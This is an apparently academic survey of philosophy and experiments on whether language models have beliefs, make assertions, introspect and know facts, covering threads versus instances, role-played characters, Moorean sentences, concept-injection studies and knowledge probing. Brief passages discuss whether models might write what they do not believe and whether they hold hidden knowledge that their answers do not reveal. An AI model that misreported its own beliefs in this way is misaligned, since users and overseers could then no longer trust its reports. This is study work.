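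In "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025), David Chalmers considers what the separate agents might be. As Congdon recounts in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Chalmers starts from people's reports that they are talking to *something* when they talk to language models. He speaks of *quasi-beliefs* to avoid having to settle whether that something has a mind. A system quasi-believes that *p* if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes *p*. Interpretationists will say that this simply is belief, while others will also require inner representations or experience. Like belief\*, the notion lets people discuss what a model quasi-believes without first agreeing on a theory of belief.

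*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the candidates Chalmers considered for what might have the beliefs. One is the model itself, the abstract function that the trained weights define. Chalmers rejects it because an abstract function need not be running anywhere, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it. Another is the hardware that runs the model, but a data centre in New York may handle one message in a conversation and one in Texas the next, and a single chip often processes several people's conversations at once. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. This fits much better, except that some services switch between a fast model and a slower, more careful one partway through a conversation. Chalmers therefore prefers the *thread*, a series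 of virtual instances in which each continues the conversation from the one before.

If threads are the believers, two conversations can hold opposite beliefs without any inconsistency. Suppose Ann and Ben use the same assistant to plan trips to the same museum. Ann pastes in an old leaflet that says the museum closes on Mondays, and Ben pastes in a newer notice that says it opens every day. The assistant tells Ann to go on Tuesday and plans Ben's visit for Monday. The two threads disagree because they were given different information, as two human travel agents might. If the trained weights were the believer instead, they would believe both that the museum opens on Mondays and that it doesn't. With threads as the believers, there would be an inconsistency only if Ann's thread gave her both answers without being given new information.

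This affects how to use outputs as evidence. What the assistant tells Ben is no evidence of what Ann's thread believes about Mondays. But if both threads say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, they are not two independent witnesses, because each gets the answer from the same weights. They are more like two pupils who learned it from one textbook. (How often conversations with one model really diverge is a question for experiment.)

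### Does anything last through a conversation?

Jonathan Birch objects that nothing in a chatbot lasts long enough to have beliefs. He argues that each step in a conversation is a separate event, although the chatbot gives people a powerful illusion of a companion who is there throughout. One step may take place in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, so ten exchanges might involve ten copies of the model. Many models are also "mixtures of experts", which send different inputs through different parts of the network. Only the written record connects one step with the next. Birch allows that a single step might involve momentary mental states, but he denies that the steps together form a lasting mind.

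Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch has overlooked how a model uses its own earlier processing. For each token, every attention layer computes and stores two lists of numbers, a *key*, which works like an index entry, and a *value*, which contains the information itself. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys and retrieves the matching values. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the best ones, the prediction after 101 tokens uses 64,000 of these links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model share the same attention layers, so sending tokens through different experts doesn't break the links.

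Some of what passes along the links looks like a plan. When researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line, a feature standing for "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote the first word of that line. The feature then influenced the words leading up to "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin argue that belief-like states persist in the same way, so there is much more continuity from step to step than Birch allows.

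Beckmann and Butlin also use the example against Chalmers. Suppose the service switches to a different model just after "His hunger". The new model can't use the old one's keys and values, so it has to compute its own from the transcript, and it may plan a different rhyme, perhaps "habit". They conclude that a new mind has replaced the old one, and that the virtual instance is therefore a better candidate than the thread. If the *same* model moves to another data centre, it usually has to recompute its keys and values too, but it gets almost exactly the same numbers, including the plan for "rabbit".

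But this last point also helps Birch. If a new copy of the model can recover everything from the transcript, then the transcript and the weights were always enough to determine the inner states, and he had already granted those two kinds of continuity. The disagreement is about whether something that vanishes and is then rebuilt exactly has lasted. For beliefs, the answer may not matter much. Ann's leaflet is still in the transcript after any switch, so whatever takes over will almost certainly keep saying that the museum closes on Mondays. The choice between threads and instances matters more for states that the model never wrote down, such as the plan for a rhyme.

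### Characters

A single conversation can also contain more than one apparent believer, because users can ask a model to play a part or trick it into abandoning its usual manner. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, compares language models to actors or authors who can produce a vast range of characters, including the assistant. Beckmann and Butlin think some of these characters are stable enough to matter when deciding who believes what. They cite evidence that a direction in a model's activations that marks claims as true or false depends on which character the model is playing. They therefore propose two candidates besides the virtual instance: a character within one conversation, and a character as one model produces it across many conversations.

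In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend the view that characters have minds. They argue from interpretationism, which they do not try to prove. On Dennett's version, a mind is a "real pattern" if attributing beliefs and desires gives a much shorter description of what happens than the physical details would, and still predicts it well. For example, a user who has told an assistant off for being condescending can predict that it will apologise if it is condescending again, although nobody can predict its next reply by calculating what the chips will do.

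They compare this with two cases in which people treat something as having a mind. In the film *Cast Away*, Chuck, a man stranded on an island, befriends a volleyball he calls Wilson. If Chuck's brother joined him and each tried to predict Wilson's moods separately, they would have no reason to agree, because the ball does nothing to prove either of them right or wrong. A chatbot's character responds, so two users with the same wrong guess about it would both have to correct that guess.

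The other case is harder for Keeling and Street. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons & Dragons as a ruthless queen and a bard. We can predict the game quite well by attributing desires to the queen, yet she has no mind. Keeling and Street explain that attributing minds to the players predicts everything that attributing minds to the characters does, and also predicts what happens when somebody steps out of the game to argue about the rules. One could object that the assistant is likewise a part that the model plays, as Roberta plays the queen. They answer that there is no player, because several copies of a model, or different models, may produce one character, and a model that isn't playing the assistant doesn't behave like a person at all.

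This also gives them a reply to Birch. If a character is a pattern in the conversation rather than something inside a particular network, it can survive a change of network. In *The Princess Bride*, different men take on the role of the Dread Pirate Roberts, and the character continues as long as each keeps enough of the same dispositions. Similarly, what the assistant learned early in a conversation can guide what it says later, whichever data centre produces the words.

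The argument works only if there is no better explanation at the level of the model. If, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, a steady goal of pleasing the user explained a model's behaviour in every role, then the model would be a player after all, and its characters would be like the queen. *Fictionalism about Personas* accepts that treating characters as if they had minds predicts a model's behaviour, but objects that they are fictions the model generates, and that realists can't explain how training would have produced the mental states they describe. An interpretationist will answer that training had to produce only the pattern. A representationalist has to look inside the network, and needs a standard for what would count as a belief there, such as the one Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*.

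Keeling and Street's own test also favours some characters over others. Suppose a user asks the assistant to play a student who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia. We can predict that the student will defend Sydney by crediting him with that belief. Then the user says, "Stop. What's the capital really?" and gets "Canberra". The student's beliefs can't explain that reply, but the assistant's can, since it believes that Canberra is the capital and was playing along. So the student is like the queen, and the assistant is like Roberta. By this reasoning, "Sydney" was good evidence of what the assistant thought the user wanted, but not evidence that the assistant had a false belief about Australia.

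## Whether a language model asserts what it writes

To assert something is to put it forward as true and take responsibility for it. When an assistant plays a student who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, nobody is putting that claim forward as true. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give the example of someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. She means the words but asserts nothing, and her saying them is hardly evidence that she believes them.

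When a person asserts something, her hearers expect her to give reasons for it, to avoid contradicting it, and to take it back if someone shows that it's wrong. People soon stop listening to someone who often asserts things she doesn't believe. So people mostly assert what they believe, and they are far more likely to assert a claim if they believe it than if they don't, which is why human speech is usually such good evidence of belief. Whether a model's sentences are evidence of the same kind depends partly on whether anything is answerable for them in this way.

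### What a speaker needs before she asserts

Philosophers disagree about when it is proper to assert something. Some hold that you should assert only what you believe (the *belief norm*), others that you should assert only what you have good reason to believe (the *justification norm*), and others that you should assert only what you know (the *knowledge norm*).

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who has seen the inspection results for a glass skywalk and has watched people cross it safely, but who steps back from the edge and still expects the glass to give way. These norms conflict over whether she may say "The skywalk is safe." The table compares her with a man who has a hunch about a coin and a traveller who sees a mirage where there happens to be water.

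| Speaker | Belief norm | Justification norm | Knowledge norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a hunch: "It will land tails" | Allows it | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Traveller: "There's water over there" | Allows it | Allows it | Forbids it |
| Woman at the skywalk: "It's safe" | Forbids it | Allows it | Forbids it, if knowledge requires belief |

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey defends a version of the justification norm with the case of a schoolteacher who is a devout creationist and doesn't believe in evolution. The teacher recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports evolution, and she thinks she ought to teach what the evidence supports. So she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey thinks this is a proper assertion and that the pupils come to know what the teacher told them. If knowledge requires belief, they have learned something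 from her that she doesn't know herself.

One could reply that the pupils' knowledge really comes from the biologists whose work the teacher has read, and that she only passes it on. But that is close to what many people think a language model does. The teacher differs from a model in one way that matters here, since she has judged the evidence and decided to stand behind what it supports. Her lesson is good evidence about human evolution and actively misleading evidence about what she believes. (Teachers like her are rare, which is why we can usually take a lesson as evidence of the teacher's beliefs as well.)

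### Whether the words mean anything

A model can't vouch for a claim if its words don't express one. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, by Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, argues that they don't:

1. Marks and sounds have no meaning of their own. What a speaker's words mean on an occasion depends on her intentions, including which language's conventions she intends to use.
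2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. So their outputs have no meaning, and a model that produces a sentence hasn't asserted anything.

The case for premise 1 starts from ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that what Sita said is false, although it would be true if "bat" meant a cricket bat. So her intention must have settled what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the argument to any set of marks, since the same marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada, but in Britain it may be about a car.

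They don't require speakers to think about conventions. The intention can be implicit, which on their account means that the speaker has an inner representation of flying mammals that explains why she said "bat". They deny that models have even an implicit intention. A model receives text as numbered tokens, and "bat" gets the same list of numbers whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. The same type of network can also process proteins or brain scans, so they see no way for a model to encode that its tokens are language.

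Premise 2 is the weaker one, because the argument about "bat" applies only to the input. The network's attention layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so its activations at "bat" differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard for an implicit intention would be met by an inner state that corresponded to flying mammals and explained the output. Whether models have such states has to be tested by experiments on their activations, because it can't be determined from how the text was divided into tokens.

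Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen disputed premise 1 in 2024. In an example adapted from theirs, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She had never heard of Peano, and her only belief about him is false, since Gödel proved the result. Yet when she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano. The name refers to him because she picked it up from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can get their meaning the same way, because the text it learned from consists of words with a history of meaningful use.

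Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a point from Saul Kripke. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to my pet aardvark, I'm no longer talking about the emperor. They take this to show that borrowing a word's meaning requires an intention to use it as others do. But the example shows only that a contrary intention can break the link to the community's meaning. A model that continues English text in the usual way hasn't given a word a new use like this, so it seems reasonable to let the community's meaning stand unless something overrides it.

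Even if this reply succeeds, it doesn't show that models make assertions. A photocopier that copies Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* produces meaningful sentences without asserting any of them.

### Learning from make-believe

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn from chatbots. They compare a chatbot's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. A reader can pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text and choose the most informative reading. Someone who asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and gets the reply that a bat can, will naturally take "bat" to mean the animal.

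Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, had already explained chatbot speech in terms of pretence. On his view the outputs are literally meaningless, but users treat them as speech in a game of make-believe. He compares this to children pretending that the floor is lava, with a real carpet as a prop. People can also use make-believe to learn about the prop. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine Italy as a boot and learn where the town is. Similarly, a user who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso imagines that Siri is telling her "Ouagadougou", and so learns the capital.

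This lets Mallory reject the common view that people who talk to machines are deluded. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's remarks into questions. After a few exchanges with it, his secretary asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought that such programs induced "powerful delusional thinking", but his secretary had watched him work on the program for months. Mallory finds it more plausible that she was imagining a therapist than that she believed the program was one.

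Mallory compares chatbots with scientific instruments. On that view the Canberra sentence, like a tree's rings, can be good evidence of a fact without being evidence of a belief. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator. Unlike a calculator, a chatbot explains and withdraws its answers. Mallory can reply that this only makes the chatbot a better prop, but then something inside the prop must explain how it can defend one claim and give up another when given good evidence against it. The make-believe account is about users, so it doesn't explain what that is.

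### The case for and against chatbot assertion

Williams and Bayne start with three reasons to think that chatbots assert things. First, developers train them to be informative, so being true is part of what their outputs are for. Second, chatbots seem to use words in different ways, such as to ask, warn, quote and pretend. When people complain that a chatbot has made something up, they assume it was stating a fact, not writing a story. Third, a chatbot will usually defend a claim, explain it, and retract it if the user shows that it is wrong, as we expect of people who assert things.

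The objections are that a chatbot doesn't understand its words, has no beliefs or intentions to express, doesn't keep track of what its hearer thinks, and isn't bound by the norms of assertion. Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that language models can't yet perform speech acts of any kind, and Williams and Bayne cite him both for the objection that chatbots lack intentions and for the point that they have no interests of their own. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn develop the point about interests. They hold that only something others can sanction can make assertions. Something can be sanctioned only if hearers track its credibility, it is sensitive to that tracking, and losing credibility is bad for it. Chatbots may meet the first two conditions, since people's ratings shape them in training, but Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a chatbot. They imagine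 a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a button to report an error, and say it still wouldn't be asserting the temperature.

Some philosophers have looked for a person who is responsible for what a chatbot writes. A chatbot might speak for its developer, as an eight-year-old sent to buy flour speaks for her father. But the developer usually hasn't seen the sentence and may well disagree with it. Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots *proto-asserters*. A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" has a partial grasp of the words, her hearer and the rules, so it would be odd to insist either that she has fully asserted something or that she hasn't begun to. They think chatbots are also in between, with a different mixture of abilities.

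This seems a sensible way to classify them, but anyone who wants evidence of belief needs to know which of the abilities are present. Sanctions make human assertion informative because they discourage people from saying what they don't believe. Training can discourage false or unsupported outputs whether or not the chatbot minds the penalty, so Butlin and Viebahn's last requirement may matter less for evidence than it does for assertion. However, people who rate a chatbot's answers can penalise only what looks wrong to them. They can't compare the answer with what the model believes, so their ratings reward sincerity only to the extent that sincere answers look better. (Whether models sometimes write what they don't believe is a separate question.)

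*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses a way to set aside the dispute over whether language models make assertions. If an airport announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, the same announcement from a computer is arguably one too. Even if we call the computer's version a "quasi-assertion", passengers still learn about the gate. That is enough for passengers, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the announcer believes that the flight has moved.

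### Moore's paradox

G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that some sentences are absurd to assert even though they could be true, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." This could be true because it often rains without my believing it. The usual explanation for the absurdity is that by asserting that it is raining, I represent myself as believing it, and then I deny that I do. The absurdity disappears if I only read the words aloud from a worksheet.

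Zheng and colleagues used such sentences to test whether language models grasp what assertion requires. They took 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and continued each one in three ways. The Moorean version added "but I don't believe that", the coherent one "but that's okay", and the contradictory one "but it isn't". They told twelve models that a woman had sincerely made the statement, and asked whether what she said made sense. Each model answered both with and without writing out its reasoning first. Overall, the models accepted the Moorean sentences less often than the coherent ones and more often than the contradictions, as people do. Rewording the Moorean sentences mostly made little difference, so the models weren't just recognising familiar wording.

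The researchers then set the same sentences in a classroom, where Robin has to read a line from her worksheet and add a comment. This raised acceptance of the Moorean sentences by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. A classroom might make any odd remark more acceptable, so they ran two controls. Acceptance of the coherent sentences rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. Acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which Robin isn't reading from anything, fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. Most of the effect therefore came from the difference between reading a claim and asserting it.

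Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the models reached these verdicts by reasoning about Robin's state of mind. They described twelve situations she might be in and asked the models how likely she was to say each of four sentences. Separately, they gave the models each sentence and asked how likely Robin was to be in each situation. A model that interprets Robin consistently should rate a situation as likely, given a sentence, only if it also rates her as likely to say that sentence in that situation.

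Most models failed this test. Robin, like the woman at the skywalk, has good evidence for a claim but believes the opposite. Most models answered that she would deny the claim, which fits the belief norm, and that she would not say the Moorean sentence. Yet when given the Moorean sentence, many answered that Robin might well be in that situation, which fits the justification norm. Reasoning made such mismatches more frequent. The models' written reasoning often mentioned Moore or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a fact about such sentences instead of working out what the speaker must think.

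The experiment shows that models know a good deal about what people commit themselves to when they assert things. But all the sentences were Robin's, so it leaves open whether a model represents *itself* as believing something when it writes "The side gate is closed." A model could know the rules of assertion without asserting anything, just as an anthropologist can know the rules of a ritual without taking part in it. Checking whether models avoid Moorean sentences in their own voice wouldn't settle this either, because people hardly ever write such sentences in earnest, and a model trained on their writing would avoid them too.

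### "Is it true?" and "Do you believe it?"

A developer could easily build a model that gives Moorean answers. Suppose the developer trains an assistant to answer factual questions accurately and to answer that, as an AI, it has no beliefs. A user asks whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the assistant answers yes. She then asks whether it believes this, and it answers no. Together, the answers amount to "Canberra is the capital, but I don't believe that."

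"Do you believe *p*?" is a question about the person answering, but people usually answer it by considering whether *p* is true, which is a question about the world. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you think about the clouds and not about yourself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) mention this "transparent" procedure in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. It works for people because what they conclude about the rain is what they then believe.

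If a model follows the same procedure, "Yes, I believe that Canberra is the capital" adds almost nothing to "Canberra is the capital," and someone who doubts that the plain answer expresses a belief has no more reason to think the longer one does. If the developer has trained the model to deny having beliefs, it will answer "no" whatever the claim, so its answer isn't evidence of whether it believes that Canberra is the capital. A report about belief could be independent evidence only if it depended on the model's internal state in some way that the plain answer didn't. So it matters whether models have any such access to their internal states.

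### Comparing a model with an outside observer

You can usually tell that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to go by your face or what you say. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain *privileged access*, a way of knowing about one's own states that others lack. Researchers can test for it in a model by checking whether the model reports on itself better than an outsider with the same evidence.

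Some apparent successes fail this test. After writing a sentence, a model can sometimes tell whether its sampling temperature was high or low, but a wild sentence suggests a high temperature to any reader. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore compared the model that wrote the sentence with other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that reflecting on its own state gave the first model no advantage. Models' judgments of whether a sentence is grammatical also fail the test. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), these judgments tracked the probabilities that the model itself assigned to the sentences no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

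*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that came closer to testing belief. The researchers gave models evidence against something they had learned, such as evidence that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the activations represented "Paris" and "Rome", and sorted the results into three groups. After seeing some examples, the models predicted the group correctly 42 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. But Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the model's initial number lists for the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any later processing. It did as well or better, at 50 to 57 per cent. Perhaps common names behave differently from rare ones, and a model could learn that without monitoring any conflict between its beliefs.

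### Reports of injected thoughts

Researchers can rule out clues in the text by changing a model's activations without changing the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) added a pattern representing a concept to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected "thought". The models sometimes correctly reported the injected thought, which no one could have detected from the prompt alone.

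Singh and colleagues suspected that the models were detecting only that something was odd. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt described the model as obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had seemed good at detecting injections, often reported one in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish an injection from a manipulated prompt.

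Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, tested whether models could locate a disturbance as well as notice it. They injected a concept at one of ten marked words in the prompt, or at none, and asked the model where it was. Three smaller models found the right place in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, against 10 per cent for guessing. Random patterns of the same size didn't work, so the models weren't responding just to the size of the disturbance. They also found that one small group of attention heads (parts of the attention layers) affected whether the model reported a change, and another helped to select the place. Resetting the first group to its undisturbed values suppressed the reports even when the information about place was still available.

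These reports do depend on the model's internal state and not only on the text, but they may not require much self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with nine sentences and trained a small classifier, or probe, to find the altered one from the model's activations. Early in pretraining, the probe was right 98 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of pretraining, the model was right 90 per cent of the time. The probe did better than chance even on a network with random weights. An injection is evidently easy to detect from the activations, and a model could learn to detect it without being able to report its beliefs or its reasons.

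### Training models to describe themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what the activations of Llama-3.1-8B represented. They scored each description by how well it predicted when the activation would be strong, with 100 as a perfect score. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 on its own activations, and Llama-3-8B, a close relative, scored 49.3. A much larger Llama model scored 33.8, and a Qwen model the same size as Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.1. The advantage seems to come from having similar internals, unlike a person's privileged access to their own hunger, which even a close relative can't feel.

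When the task was to predict behaviour, even this advantage disappeared. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter their behaviour. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned from examples of its own behaviour and, separately, from examples of the other's. The two models predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well, and the same was true of Llama's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

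The most promising evidence comes from *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for a hundred characters with random, hidden preferences, such as how much a quiet washing machine mattered compared with a cheap one. During training, the model was never told these preferences or asked to describe them. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how heavily it weighed each feature. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its descriptions had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. More training on choices alone raised the second correlation to 0.83. Because the preferences were random, the model couldn't have achieved this match by relying on common sense about washing machines.

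Atkinson and colleagues then tested whether whatever produced the choices also made the descriptions accurate. They trained 32 pairs of models on new characters, so that one model in each pair described its choices accurately and the other didn't. For each model, they measured which of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for describing. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. Switching on only the weights that mattered most for one task also restored much more of the other task in the accurate models than in the others. This suggests that the choice and the description had a common cause, as one would want from a genuine report.

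A similar comparison might be possible for belief. If the same internal state led a model to say that Canberra is the capital, to plan a trip there and to say that it believes this, its report would be much better evidence than the words alone. But the method isn't ready to judge a single model, because the accurate and inaccurate groups overlapped, which makes a low score only weak evidence that a report is ungrounded. Not every model can be expected to describe its own choices accurately, either. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 learned to choose well but then gave descriptions that tended to run opposite to their choices.

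## What right and wrong answers show about a model's knowledge

Models' reports about their own states are still unreliable, so researchers usually study what a model knows by asking it questions about the world and grading its answers. The grading is often easy, but the results are harder to interpret, because a model can guess correctly and can also fail to produce a fact it knows.

### Language models as knowledge bases

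Many modern knowledge bases store facts as triples, such as (France, capital, Paris). The builders of the knowledge base Cyc entered its assertions by hand, and programs that extract triples from text need a lot of preparation and make mistakes. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues proposed querying a language model instead, since its developers had already trained it on text. They turned each triple into a fill-in-the-blank sentence, such as "The capital of France is ___", and had the model rank about 21,000 words as candidates for the blank. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it predicts the missing word.

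The best model tested was BERT-large, which is tiny by today's standards. Its first choice was right for 74.5 per cent of the facts in one-to-one relations such as "capital of". A program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would have got less than 2 per cent of these right. Across all 41 relations taken from Wikidata, a large public knowledge base, BERT-large scored 32 per cent and that program would have scored 22. The overall score is much weaker evidence of knowledge than the score on one-to-one relations, because a program could get most of it while ignoring who or what each question was about.

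Some individual right answers are weak evidence too. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", BERT gave Rome and Florence almost the same probability, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. The right answer is Florence, but someone who had never heard of Conti could have guessed these cities from his name. If BERT had given Florence a slightly higher probability than Rome, it would have counted as knowing where he was born. Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might have learned only which names tend to occur together.

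They also argued that their scores were a lower bound on what the models knew, because a different wording might have produced the right answer where theirs hadn't. Wrong answers could make the scores too low for this reason, but lucky guesses raise the scores, so they could also be too high.

### Paraphrase, negation and reversal

If a model knows a fact, its answer shouldn't change when the question is slightly reworded. Early models often failed this test. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is ___" with "Berlin" but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called ___" with "Hamburg".

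*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models: Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly* (2019) added negations to Petroni's sentences or put a misleading word before them, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". According to *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this research, either change made BERT's accuracy drop sharply. This also weakens the evidence from BERT's right answers. If a system completes both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", it would probably write "fly" whether or not it had learned that birds fly, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

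The third failure is the "reversal curse", which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in a 2024 paper. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer "What is B?" For example, it might correctly answer "Where did the band Oasis play their first gig?" but not "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

Some of these problems have persisted more than others. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking about each fact in both directions and in two wordings. In 104 statistical tests, they found no significant difference between the wordings. The tests compared overall distributions of scores, so rewording could still have changed which facts a model got right. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, also found that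 changing the prompt could switch a small model from always answering yes to always answering no.

Villuri and colleagues' main experiment is also a test of negation. They gave models premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did not follow, and most of those were the correct conclusion with a "not" added or removed. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered yes every time. A related model with 4 billion parameters was right 93 per cent of the time. So a model no longer has to be large to handle ordinary negation, though the smallest ones can still fail completely.

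Models still have some trouble with reversed questions. GPT-5 could answer the direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had stored (by a test described below) and the reverse questions for 74 per cent. When it reasoned before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. When Calderon and colleagues offered a choice of answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. A model that can pick Oasis from a list has evidently learned something that links the band to the Boardwalk, even if it can't produce the name unaided.

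### Five definitions of knowledge

Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy, restated them for language models, and asked 105 people how far they agreed with each. About half the respondents were philosophers and 36 per cent were computer scientists.

| Definition | What it requires of a model | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Confidence in a true claim and everything that follows from it, and in nothing that conflicts with it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
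| Justified true belief | Confidence in a true claim, plus a justification that people can at least partly interpret | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | The claim is in the model's store of knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | Confidence in a true claim, caused only by aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Useful prediction | Confidence in a true claim, and probably in the relevant claims that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

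(The survey question about true belief didn't mention what follows from a claim, so people were voting on a simpler definition than the one in the table.)

Fierro and colleagues tried several of these definitions on Llama-3-8B. It answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. The two answers about eggs imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so under the true-belief definition Llama doesn't count as knowing that they are. It does under the justified-belief definition, because when asked to explain, it listed the features that make an animal a mammal and noted that platypuses lack some of them. It also does under the useful-prediction definition, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right for nearly all mammals.

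The first verdict seems too harsh. A zoologist might well say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they generally don't, and Llama's explanation suggests that it was treating platypuses as an exception. Also, no person meets the requirement to believe everything that follows from a claim, which was the problem with Newell's knowledge level too. The useful-prediction definition sensibly avoids this problem by limiting the requirement to relevant consequences.

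The virtue definition was the most popular overall and excludes lucky guesses, but it is the hardest to test. Fierro and colleagues mention one partial test, which discards any fact that a model gets right without using a critical part of the question. For example, if BERT could predict from Conti's first name alone that he was born in Florence, that answer wouldn't count.

When asked whether language models know anything now, 11 per cent of the philosophers said yes and 54 per cent said no. Among the computer scientists, 34 per cent said yes and 31 per cent said no. In both groups, more people thought models could know things in theory. These answers date from 2024, but better models alone might not change them much, because the two groups also disagreed about what knowledge is.

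### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

All of these tests can be unfair to a model that has a fact but puts something else first. Some newer tests therefore look at how a model ranks several possible answers. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) describes one that compares a true statement with plausible false ones and checks which the model finds most probable. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition of knowledge. Take every pair of a right answer and a plausible wrong answer to a question. A model's knowledge of the fact, *K*, is

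*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

*K* depends on the scoring method, which can use the model's output probabilities or its activations. Suppose a question about Australia's capital has four candidate answers, two of them right. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Output probability | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra (right) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Sydney (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
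| The city of Canberra (right) | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Melbourne (wrong) | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The two correct answers and two wrong answers form four pairs. The model gives "Canberra" a higher output probability than both wrong answers, but gives "The city of Canberra" a higher probability than only "Melbourne". Output probability therefore ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so *K* is 3/4. The probe, which scores each answer from the model's activations, ranks all four correctly, so its *K* is 1. The relative gap is (1 − 0.75)/0.75, or 33 per cent. If a probe finds more knowledge than any method based on outputs, Gekhman and colleagues call the difference hidden knowledge.

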